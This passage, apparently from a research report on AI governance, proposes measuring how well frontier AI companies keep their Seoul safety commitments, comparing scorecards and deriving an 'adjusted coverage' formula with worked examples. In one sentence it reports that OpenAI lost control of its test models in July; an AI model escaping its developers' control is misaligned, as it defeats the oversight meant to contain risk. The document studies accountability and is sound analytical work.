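A rater can score a company against the text in force, which sets out its current commitments and which outsiders can look up. But a company could then delete nearly all of its commitments and still score 100 percent for keeping the rest. Scoring against the text at signing shows whether the regime has retained the commitments it obtained. Several signatories, including Meta and xAI, had no framework in May 2024, so a rater would have to use the first final version of theirs.

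Scoring against the strongest text captures every weakening of a commitment, including commitments made after signing, but it also penalizes ambition. A company that tried a demanding rule for a year and found it unworkable would be penalized permanently, while Birch, which never promised to pause, would lose nothing. Companies that expected this treatment would have good reason to promise little.

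The text in force is the best basis for adjusted coverage, provided that the rater scores the substance of that same text. Anthropic's weaker pause promise should then lower its score for substance but not for observance, since that would count the same loss twice. The comparison with the text at signing should appear beside the coverage figure, so that readers can tell whether coverage fell because companies rewrote their frameworks or because they stopped following them.

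A company's past revisions also help predict how long its current text will last. Anthropic made its pause promise conditional less than nine months before announcing that it had met one of the thresholds the promise covered. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. A promise that a company tends to revise just before it becomes hard to keep offers less protection than its wording suggests. This holds even though the reasons for revising may be innocent, since companies learn most about a threshold when they get close to it.

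### Restraint that no framework required

Companies sometimes do more than they have promised. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models.

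Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. He still thought that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. The company's documents had given little reason to expect the announcement. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had interpreted its stock market filing to mean that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own.

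Anthropic gets no credit for any of this under a measure built on commitments. Substance depends on what the framework requires, and Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version as current two days after the announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Observance depends on whether Anthropic's conduct matches that framework, and it would also have matched if Anthropic had started training in November.

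OpenAI's restraint a few months earlier fits the measure better. After finding preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the critical tier for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating on 1 September. Because OpenAI's framework restricts development at that tier, a rater could count the pause as some evidence of observance. Both companies slowed down over similar worries, but the measure would count only OpenAI's restraint, because only its framework mentions stopping in that situation.

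The delay doesn't count as a commitment because Anthropic could resume training at any time, or skip the delay for its next model, without breaking a promise. Outsiders therefore can't rely on it when they plan. But the delay may still reduce risk while it lasts, so a rater should record it separately, with its dates and the company's reasons. Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time. The same restraint would count if Anthropic wrote into its policy that it would not begin pretraining until its security and alignment met a stated standard.

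## Company scorecards and why they disagree

Anthropic's training delay doesn't count under a measure based on commitments, but a rater assessing the whole company can consider it. A scorecard is an outside body's published rating of several AI companies using common criteria. Its grades or percentages could serve as a discount factor, but the scorecards disagree. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on one and only a quarter as high on another. IBM, which has published no safety framework, ranks first on a third scorecard, with 95 points out of 100.

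### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, covers nine companies. The institute chose them mainly using a leaderboard of model capability, but it also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. No later edition had appeared by 2 December 2026, when the institute's home page still listed the summer one. The previous winter editions came out in November 2024 and December 2025, so another may be due soon.

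The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is a heading under which the institute's staff collect facts, not a test that a company passes or fails. The staff draw on company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert grades every domain. Each expert decides how much weight to give an indicator.

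To combine the grades, the institute turns letters into numbers: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F. A company's overall score is

G = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₆) / 6

where each g is the average of the reviewers' grades in one domain. Since the domains count equally, an indicator tends to matter more in a small domain. If the reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, each of the four on safety frameworks would make up 4.2 percent of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing 1.7 percent. Nobody outside the panel knows the real weights.

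The table gives the results, with the overall scores from the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition for comparison.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Winter 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | 2.08 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | 1.10 |
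| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | 0.98 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | 1.02 |
| Mistral AI | 0.33 | F | F | F | Not graded |

The letter grades appear to be rounded down, which makes them less reliable than the numerical scores. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, but that took it below 2.3, the minimum for a C+, so its grade dropped to a C. (The results chapter of the same edition still lists it as a C+.) Rounding also hides why Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades match Z.ai's in five domains and are better in the sixth, yet its overall score is 0.01 lower. An F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

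### Grades for documents and grades for conduct

Of the six domains, only Safety Frameworks covers what companies' published policies say. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company has run on its current flagship models, and the Future of Life Institute explicitly excludes stated commitments from it. Current Harms covers outcomes, such as serious incidents and scores on safety benchmarks.

The other three domains assess both documents and conduct. Under Governance and Accountability, for example, reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Considering conduct is an advantage over the study of the White House commitments, which gave companies credit despite contrary conduct. Existential Safety covers companies' stated strategies and published research. Information Sharing covers disclosures,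 signatures on voluntary commitments and lobbying.

Even the grades for conduct rest mostly on what companies say about themselves. The institute cannot verify these claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

The reviewers also judge companies by their own standards, which are not necessarily those the companies promised to meet. They criticised all nine companies for not running human uplift trials on their flagship models. These trials are controlled experiments that test whether a model makes people better at causing harm. They would be valuable, but the Seoul text does not specifically require them. The Current Harms domain is even less related to the Seoul commitments, since it covers watermarking, privacy and military contracts. xAI failed that domain partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. This is a serious failure,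 but it is not evidence about whether xAI followed a framework on weapons and loss of control.

One of the 37 indicators directly concerns the Seoul commitments. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's entry comes from its own survey answer. xAI did not return the survey, and its entry cites no other evidence. A rater who took this indicator at face value would put Meta ahead of OpenAI on observance, but a company can finish implementing a framework sooner if the framework requires less.

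The evidence on xAI's framework was also out of date. The grading sheet lists the August 2025 version, which xAI had replaced at the end of December. The reviewers therefore seem to have relied on the old version when they gave xAI a D and criticised it for lacking any oversight body. For Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the sheet lists versions from April 2026.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

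SaferAI gives Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to what each scorecard measures. SaferAI rates only the companies' safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework lost marks for hedged wording, while Meta's commits the company more explicitly to working out how a model could lead to a catastrophe and describes in more detail how it will monitor models after release.

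Stein-Perlman (2025) instead scored the actions companies take to reduce extreme risks, in seven categories. Google DeepMind led Meta in every one, scoring 52 percent to Meta's 25 for publishing and supporting safety research, and 29 percent to Meta's 6 for testing models for dangerous abilities. Meta scored zero for preventing misuse, protecting its model weights, sharing information about risks and planning ahead. A well-written framework could not make up for those zeros. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent on both scorecards by coincidence.

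The difference in subject explains only part of the disagreement. The four indicators in the Future of Life Institute's Safety Frameworks domain come from SaferAI and, like SaferAI's study, cover published frameworks. In December 2025, the month that study came out, the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+. SaferAI scored Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind.

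The reviewers may have penalised hedged wording less than SaferAI did, or given more weight to the parts where Google DeepMind was stronger. A company's wider reputation may also have influenced their view of its framework. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. By summer 2026, after Meta had published a more detailed framework, the gap had shrunk to a C against a C-.

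Stein-Perlman's scores are also out of date. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, before Meta released its new framework and Anthropic made its pause promise conditional.

### How IBM scored 95 without a framework

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) from Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as training data, computing power and water. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions. The average was about 41, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

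Only one of the 100 indicators covers whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, and a company can meet it even if those thresholds are poor. A few others cover related subjects, such as risk evaluations and protection against theft of the model. A company could therefore have no framework for severe risks and lose only a few points. IBM's score is good evidence that it is open about how it builds its models, but not about what it would do if one became dangerous.

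Companies can also score badly on things that a commitment they signed does not cover. Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Amazon, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and design. All five signed the commitments made in Seoul, but those do not include disclosing a model's size.

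Whether a company takes part also affects its score. Seven companies, including IBM, prepared their own reports for the index. The researchers gathered the information themselves for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The companies that prepared reports scored considerably higher, so part of IBM's lead probably reflects its willingness to take part.

The index also places Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the middle, though all five were in the top six in the study of the White House commitments. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one. The rankings also differ because the White House commitments don't cover disclosure of training data or computing power, which companies often treat as commercial secrets.

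Comparisons over time need similar care. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers had rewritten many indicators and added companies. Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training.

### Credit for signing

If a rater multiplied each signatory's weight by its overall score in the AI Safety Index, the signature would count twice, because it puts the company in the sum and also raises its score. The Seoul commitments are one of the ten indicators in the index's Information Sharing domain. If those indicators are weighted equally, full marks for signing would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score. That is trivial for Anthropic but would be a fifth of Mistral AI's 0.33. Mistral AI also signed the EU Code of Practice, which is another of the ten indicators.

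Signing also affects the Safety Frameworks grades. The Future of Life Institute reports that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Z.ai have no framework but got some credit for signing safety commitments. For the three Chinese companies, the evidence was a domestic pledge. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic". Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also got a small increase for having dedicated safety teams. As a result, Z.ai has a D- without a framework, only one step below xAI, which has one.

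A rater can easily correct this part by first setting pᵢ to 0 for every company without a published framework, which removes Z.ai's D- from the calculation. But nobody can subtract the credit for signing from the overall score, because the reviewers' weights are unknown.

### Scorecards that share evidence

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rate Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as the best two. This agreement is less reassuring than it would be from independent raters, because SaferAI gave the institute both its indicators and the underlying evidence. If SaferAI's staff had overlooked a clause in OpenAI's framework, the institute's reviewers could easily have missed it too. The reviewers did their own scoring, so their grades are a partial check on SaferAI's judgement, but a much weaker one on its reading of the documents.

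The institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research for its Existential Safety domain, adding newer work and more companies. Averaging the three scorecards would therefore count some evidence more than once.

### Missing signatories

Each scorecard leaves out many of the twenty Seoul signatories.

| Scorecard | What it rates | Seoul signatories rated | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
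| SaferAI (March 2026 version) | Text of safety frameworks | 12 | Around the end of 2025 |
| AI Safety Index | Policies, conduct and disclosure | 7 | Up to 3 June 2026 |
| Transparency Index | Disclosure about main models | 8 | 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Actions against extreme risks | 6 | Up to September 2025 |

Only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI appear on all four scorecards. The AI Safety Index omits seven signatories that have published frameworks: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia.

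Giving the missing companies the average grade of the others would probably be too generous. On SaferAI's scale, the five companies with frameworks that the institute also graded average 25 percent, while the seven it left out average 15 percent. Developers of the most capable models tend to have more detailed frameworks.

### Letters as numbers

Letter grades are ordered categories. A B- is better than a C+, and a C+ is better than a C, but the letters don't show whether the two steps are the same size. The institute's conversion makes most steps about equal, at 0.3 or 0.4 points, but the step from D- to F is 0.7. The conversion follows a convention from American universities, which use it to average students' marks.

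Discount factors must reflect how far apart companies are as well as how they rank, because a company with a factor of 0.6 counts for twice as much as one with 0.3. In Safety Frameworks, OpenAI's C+ is worth 2.3 times xAI's D on the institute's scale. It would be worth three times the D if each step up from F counted as one point, and no evidence supports either ratio.

Percentage scores need no conversion, but they still depend on judgement and can be hard to interpret. In response to Stein-Perlman's post *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 percent would mean. Stein-Perlman had already said that he did not feel great about the numbers but thought they were much better than nothing, and that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. On the site, he called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". SaferAI's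 written criteria and seven fixed scoring levels make its percentages easier to interpret, but its weights are also judgements.

### The raters' own positions

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. When the summer edition came out, Axios quoted the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". Some of the institute's views affect what it measures. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive signed, but no leader of the other eight companies did. A company could keep every safety commitment it has made and still oppose such a ban. Another indicator records whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

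The Future of Life Institute's main safeguard is having seven reviewers, rather than its own staff, award the grades. It names all seven, who include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. It says it chose them partly because they had no conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. Averaging their grades limits any one reviewer's influence.

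However, averaging does not remove a leaning that several reviewers share. David Krueger, another of the seven, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". Sneha Revanur, also a reviewer, leads Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework earlier in the year. People who know the subject well usually have opinions about it, and this does not show that either reviewer graded unfairly. But readers cannot check, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only selected comments.

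A panel that is equally strict with every company will lower all the scores without changing the ranking. That strictness matters more for a discount factor than for a league table, because adjusted coverage depends on the level of the scores.

SaferAI's most obvious conflict of interest is over G42, whose framework it helped to write. SaferAI had no outside reviewers, but Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for every score, so a sceptic can challenge its ratings more easily than the institute's grades. G42's score would still be more convincing if someone outside SaferAI had checked it.

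The Transparency Index also had a possible conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the team had finished all the scores by then, that he did no further work on the project, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

### Choosing a scorecard for each discount

SaferAI's ratings are the best choice for substance. They cover all twelve published frameworks on METR's list, they are based only on the text, and readers can inspect or reweight the individual scores. A rater should use the July 2026 update for companies that have since revised their frameworks. The institute's Safety Frameworks grades are a useful second opinion on the five companies they cover. A large disagreement between the two, like the one over Google DeepMind in 2025, is a reason to reread the documents.

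No scorecard measures observance well. The institute's Risk Assessment domain comes closest, because paragraph I of the Seoul text requires companies to assess their models' risks and the domain covers whether they did. Its evidence predates July, when OpenAI lost control of its test models, and does not show whether companies kept to their own thresholds or applied the safeguards they had promised. A rater would have to add evidence from watchdogs, investigations and audits for each company. For public reporting, the Transparency Index could help with its indicator for whether a company evaluates a model's risks before release and publishes the results at release, which would catch a late model card like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

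The institute's overall score is unsuitable for either discount, because it mixes what the two discounts measure with matters on which the Seoul signatories made no promises. AI Lab Watch is too old to measure coverage in 2026. Using the whole Transparency Index would give IBM a factor of 0.95 and xAI 0.14, although xAI has published a framework and IBM has not.

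## Calculating adjusted coverage

Health statisticians face a similar problem when they count the people a service reaches. A clinic may see every pregnant woman in a district and still do little for them if it has no working blood pressure cuff, or if they never take the tablets it gives them. Statisticians therefore reduce the number of people reached, first for the quality of care and then for patients' adherence, and call the result effective coverage. The same arithmetic can turn a count of signatories into adjusted coverage, with the substance of their commitments in place of quality and observance in place of adherence.

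### Effective coverage in health

Karim and de Savigny (2023), in *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization. Tanahashi thought the usual measures of coverage focused too narrowly on whether people could get to a service, and proposed measuring several stages, including first contact, continued use and quality. Researchers largely ignored the paper for thirty years. In 1985 Peter Tugwell and colleagues in Canada, who did not cite it, described a similar chain of conditional probabilities. Each is the chance that someone who has passed all the earlier stages will pass the next one. The probabilities multiply, so modest losses at each stage can produce a large total loss. If a treatment loses a fifth of the remaining patients at each of five stages, only 33 percent benefit.

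Researchers now usually present the chain as a cascade. *Advances in the measurement of coverage for RMNCH and nutrition* (Amouzou, Leslie and colleagues, 2019) proposes one with six steps: people visit a service, the service has the staff and supplies it needs, patients receive the treatment, the treatment meets the recommended standard, patients follow the instructions, and their health benefits. *Effective coverage measurement in maternal, newborn, child, and adolescent health and nutrition* (Marsh, Muzigaba and colleagues, 2020) reports that an expert group convened by WHO and UNICEF adopted nearly the same steps. The group said that effective coverage should ideally be the share of people in need whose health improved because of the service. For routine antenatal care, the group recommended stopping at quality, because it is hard to trace an outcome to one service. A measure of AI commitments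 also has to stop before outcomes, because nobody has measured how much harm the frameworks prevent.

Anindya, Marthias and colleagues (2021), in *Socioeconomic inequalities in effective service coverage*, applied a cascade to antenatal care in 39 low- and middle-income countries, using surveys of about 355,000 women who had recently given birth. The table converts their results to numbers per hundred women.

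| Stage | Women per 100 | Share remaining from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had given birth in the past three years | 100 | |
| Saw a skilled provider at least once | 81 | 81% |
| Made at least four visits | 53 | 66% |
| Also had blood pressure, urine and blood checks, and got iron tablets | 37 | 69% |
| Also took iron for at least 90 days | 24 | 66% |

Counting only contact with a provider would give coverage of 81 percent, more than three times the share of women who reached the last stage. No stage lost much more than a third of the women who had got that far.

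In this cascade each woman either passes a stage or fails it. Sheffel, Carter and colleagues (2025) used scores instead in *Effective coverage for maternal health*. They gave each woman a 1 if she had attended antenatal care and a 0 if she had not. They multiplied this by a quality score from 0 to 1 for the kind of facility she had used in her region, then averaged the results over all the women. Quality-adjusted coverage was on average 52 percentage points lower than attendance. Multiplying a company's signature by a score for its framework is the same kind of calculation.

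The stages form a chain only if each one is measured among the people who passed the stage before. Amouzou and colleagues point out that a woman can use a contraceptive correctly even after poor counselling, so a survey that measures each stage separately may find more people at a later stage than at an earlier one. Sheffel and colleagues found this in Nepal and Sierra Leone, where women reported receiving more of the recommended care than expected from the clinics' scores for equipment and training. For AI commitments, the chain holds if observance means how far a company keeps the commitments in its own framework, but evidence about its general conduct fits less well.

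### The formula

Let qᵢ be company i's score for substance and oᵢ its score for observance, each from 0 to 1. The weight wᵢ and the signature sᵢ are the same as for nominal coverage. Adjusted coverage is then

A = Σ wᵢsᵢqᵢoᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The discount factor for each signatory is qᵢoᵢ. If every signatory scored 1 on both, adjusted coverage would equal nominal coverage. A signatory without a published framework gets a qᵢ of 0 because it has no text to score, so the formula does not need a separate term for publication.

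If substance is the share of a full standard that a signatory commits to, and observance is the share of those commitments it keeps, their product is the share of the standard that it both promised and carried out. Suppose the standard consists of 20 equally important practices, and Alder's framework commits it to ten of them, of which it carries out eight. Its substance is 0.5, its observance is 0.8, and the product is 0.4, or eight practices out of 20. If the practices differ in importance and Alder broke its two most important commitments, 0.4 is too high, and the rater should weight the commitments by importance when scoring observance.

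Each company's substance score has to be multiplied by its observance score before averaging across companies. If one company scores 0.9 on both and another scores 0.1 on both, their products are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Multiplying the average substance score by the average observance score would give only 0.25, because the separate averages don't reflect that the company with the stronger framework is also the more reliable one.

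### Other ways to combine the scores

A rater could also take the lower of the two scores, or apply a threshold rule to both. The table compares these methods with the product, using invented scores for three companies.

| Company | Substance | Observance | Product | Lower score | Threshold of 50% on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60% | 90% | 54% | 60% | 100% |
| Birch | 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
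| Cedar | 60% | 30% | 18% | 30% | 0% |
| Coverage of the three | | | 27% | 33% | 33% |

Multiplying assumes that credit is proportional to each score, so a company that fully observes a half-strength framework counts the same as one that half observes a full-strength one. The scores must also have a meaningful zero and ratios, so that 40 percent is worth twice as much as 20 percent. The available ratings do not clearly meet that requirement.

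Taking the lower score assumes that only the weaker factor matters. Alder's observance could fall from 90 to 60 percent without changing its result. This rule never gives less than the product, and it can be the right choice when both scores are shares of the same list. Suppose a company has promised ten of 20 practices, and outsiders know that it carries out eight of the 20, but not which eight. The true figure is 40 percent, the lower of its two scores, if all eight are among the ten it promised, and zero if none are. The product would be 20 percent, which rests on the odd assumption that the company is no more likely to carry out a practice because it promised to.

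A threshold rule assumes that anything below the standard is worth nothing and that all companies above it are worth the same. The rater only has to decide whether each company passes, without deciding how much each point on the scale is worth. But a small change in one score can add a whole company to the count or remove one.

Averaging the two scores would be a mistake, because it would give Birch 55 percent for perfectly observing a framework that requires almost nothing, and would rank Birch above Cedar.

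### Worked example: the twenty Seoul signatories

The results below illustrate the method and are not estimates of how much protection the Seoul commitments provide. They use equal weights, the list of publishers in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the March 2026 scores from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, so they describe the frameworks as they stood around the end of 2025. The first calculation sets observance to 1 for every company to isolate the effect of substance.

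All twenty companies signed, which gives coverage of 100 percent. Only twelve published, which lowers it to 60 percent. The twelve publishers' raw scores are 34, 33, 24, 21, 20, 18, 18, 16, 16, 11, 10 and 8 percent. They add up to 229 percent, or the equivalent of 2.29 fully covered companies. The other eight signatories add nothing, so dividing 2.29 by 20 gives coverage of 11 percent.

Full credit on that scale requires a perfect score against SaferAI's aspirational standard. Dividing each score by 54 percent, the peer ceiling, gives full credit to a framework that combines the best provisions companies have already adopted. This raises Anthropic's factor from 0.34 to 0.63 and Cohere's from 0.08 to 0.15. The total rises to 2.29 / 0.54 = 4.24 companies, and coverage to 21 percent.

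| Rule for substance | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (signatures only) | 20 / 20 | 100% |
| Any published framework | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| Raw score | 2.29 / 20 | 11% |
| Score divided by peer ceiling | 4.24 / 20 | 21% |
| Threshold of 20% | 5 / 20 | 25% |
| Threshold of 30% | 2 / 20 | 10% |

Anthropic, OpenAI, G42 and Meta exceed the lower threshold, and Google DeepMind meets it exactly. Only Anthropic and OpenAI reach the higher one.

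Health researchers have used both kinds of scale. The formula in *Effective coverage as a new approach to health system performance assessment*, a review of earlier studies, compares the benefit a service delivers with the most it could deliver at ideal quality, which resembles using raw scores. *Effective Coverage* (Ng, Fullman and colleagues, 2014) defines the benefit relative to what a health system could deliver "given its capacity", and its national formula includes a term for maximum performance. Dividing by the peer ceiling is similar, because it doesn't mark companies down for practices that nobody in the industry has adopted yet.

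The ceiling can change from year to year, which makes adjusted coverage harder to compare over time. If one company's new provisions raised the ceiling from 54 to 60 percent, every other company's factor would fall by a tenth, even if its framework had not changed. Using the first year's ceiling throughout avoids this problem.

The same numbers can be used to compare ways of improving coverage. If the eight missing companies all published frameworks with the median score of 18 percent, the share of signatories with a framework would rise from 60 to 100 percent, but adjusted coverage on raw scores would rise only from 11 to 19 percent. If the twelve existing publishers all reached the peer ceiling instead, adjusted coverage would be 32 percent, even without frameworks from the other eight. Karim and de Savigny credit Marcel Tanner, a Swiss public health researcher, with an early version of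 the point that fixing one or two steps in a chain has little effect on the final result.

### Adding a stand-in for observance

No one has scored how well the twelve publishers follow their own frameworks. The closest scores come from Wang and colleagues, who rated companies on their commitments to the White House. These are a poor substitute because they concern another pledge and count only what companies had publicly proved by the end of 2024, before many of the Seoul frameworks existed. The calculation shows how to include observance and handle missing scores, but it does not estimate how far companies keep their Seoul commitments.

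Eight of the twelve publishers have both scores. The table uses the White House scores with the automatic passes removed.

| Company | Substance | Stand-in for observance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | 27.4% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 77% | 26.2% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | 15.4% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | 14.1% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | 13.1% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | 12.1% |
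| Nvidia | 16% | 42% | 6.7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 35% | 2.8% |
| Total | 168% | | 117.8% |

G42, Magic, Naver and xAI never signed the White House commitments, so they have no observance score. Since observance must lie between 0 and 1, the rater can calculate coverage at both extremes. If all four scored 0, the total would stay at 117.8 percent, or 1.178 companies, and coverage would be 1.178 / 20 = 6 percent. If all four scored 1, their substance scores of 24, 11, 10 and 16 percent would count in full and add 0.61 companies, and coverage would be 1.788 / 20 = 9 percent. Wang and colleagues' original scores, which include the automatic passes, give the same 6 to 9 percent after rounding.

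IBM and Inflection AI also have White House scores, but these do not affect the result because neither company has published a framework. A missing observance score widens the range in proportion to the company's substance score, so the four companies out of twenty without observance scores widen it by only three points.

Giving G42, Magic, Naver and xAI the average observance of the other eight companies, 65 percent, would produce a single figure of 8 percent. That figure would look more precise, but it would rest on a guess that the four behave like a group made up mostly of large American companies. Guessing a company's observance from the quality of its framework would be no more reliable. In health, *Methodological considerations for linking household and healthcare provider data* (Carter, Leslie and colleagues, 2021) found little evidence that well-equipped clinics reliably give better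 care, or that their patients have better outcomes.

Using the lower of the two scores instead gives 8 to 11 percent. Substance is the lower score for all eight companies in the table, so their observance has no effect on the result. Halving any one company's White House score would not change it. This rule is a poor choice while frameworks score this low, because it hardly responds to observance.

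### Worked example: nine leading developers

The second example uses the Future of Life Institute's nine companies and again sets observance to 1. Seven of the nine signed in Seoul (78 percent), and five published frameworks (56 percent). The table rates the substance of the five frameworks in two ways, once with SaferAI's scores and once with the institute's own Safety Frameworks grades, converted to numbers and divided by 4.3, the value of an A+.

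| Company | SaferAI, raw | SaferAI, divided by 54% | Institute's grade | Grade as points | Points divided by 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 63% | B- | 2.7 | 63% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 61% | C+ | 2.3 | 53% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 37% | C | 2.0 | 47% |
| Meta | 21% | 39% | C- | 1.7 | 40% |
| xAI | 16% | 30% | D | 1.0 | 23% |
| Total | 124% | 230% | | 9.7 | 226% |
| Coverage of the nine | 14% | 26% | | | 25% |

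Coverage is 1.24 / 9 = 14 percent with SaferAI's raw scores and 2.26 / 9 = 25 percent with the institute's grades. Dividing SaferAI's scores by the peer ceiling gives almost the same result as the institute's grades, so most of the gap comes from where each scale places full credit rather than from the institute's reviewers thinking much better of the frameworks.

The close match is partly luck, because the two sources differ by eight to ten points on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in opposite directions, and they rated different versions of some frameworks. Using the lower rating for each company gives 24 percent, and using the higher gives 27 percent. Sheffel and colleagues faced a similar choice for women who had visited more than one kind of clinic. They used the average score and noted that using the highest or lowest score would have given a maximum or minimum estimate of quality.

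Z.ai has a D- from the institute but no framework, so its qᵢ is 0. Using its grade instead would add 0.7 / 4.3 = 0.16 companies and raise coverage to 27 percent. Alibaba Cloud also has a D-, but it never signed, so its sᵢ is 0 and its grade has no effect.

The institute appears to round its grades down, so a B- could mean anything from 2.7 to just under 3.0. If all five companies were at the top of their bands, coverage would be about 29 percent. If every step from F to A+ were treated as equal, on a scale from 0 to 12, the five companies would get 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2 points, and coverage would fall to 22 percent.

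Adding the White House scores to SaferAI's raw scores would lower coverage of the nine to between 9 and 11 percent. Only xAI's score is missing here, so the range is narrower than for the twenty signatories.

### Which choices matter most

The threshold affects the result more than anything else. The table applies different thresholds to the same SaferAI scores for the twenty signatories.

| Minimum score | Companies that pass | Coverage |
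|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 55% |
| 15% | 9 | 45% |
| 20% | 5 | 25% |
| 25% | 2 | 10% |
| 30% | 2 | 10% |
| 35% | 0 | 0% |

A rater who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could report almost any figure up to 55 percent. Small scoring errors can also change coverage at a threshold of 20 percent, because several companies score close to it. If SaferAI had rated every framework two points lower, only three companies would reach the threshold, and coverage would be 15 percent. If it had rated them all two points higher, seven would reach it, and coverage would be 35 percent. With the same errors, the graded result would stay between 10 and 13 percent.

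Under a graded rule, the choice of scale affects the result most. Switching from raw scores to the peer ceiling nearly doubles the result and adds ten percentage points for the twenty signatories. Including the White House scores lowers the raw figure by two to six points.

SaferAI's weights for its four dimensions affect total coverage, which depends on the companies' combined score, much less than they affect the ranking. Coverage of the twenty on raw scores would be 10 percent if only risk identification counted and 13 percent if only risk governance did. The other two dimensions fall in between, so no weighting of the four could take the result outside that range.

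The choice of scale can also affect the result more than changes in the companies do. The Future of Life Institute's overall scores are unsuitable as discounts, but they show how much one set of ratings moved between December 2025 and July 2026. Dividing the five publishers' overall scores by 4.3 and averaging over the nine companies gives 24 percent for the winter edition and 23 percent for the summer one, although xAI got much worse and Meta improved. Switching scales between editions would produce a far larger change that had nothing to do with either company.

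Anthropic's score is a weak point because SaferAI's March figures predate the company's current policy. If the new policy scored 24 percent instead of 34, coverage of the twenty would fall by half a percentage point on raw scores. With a threshold of 30 percent, coverage would fall from 10 to 5 percent.

### Counting each fault once

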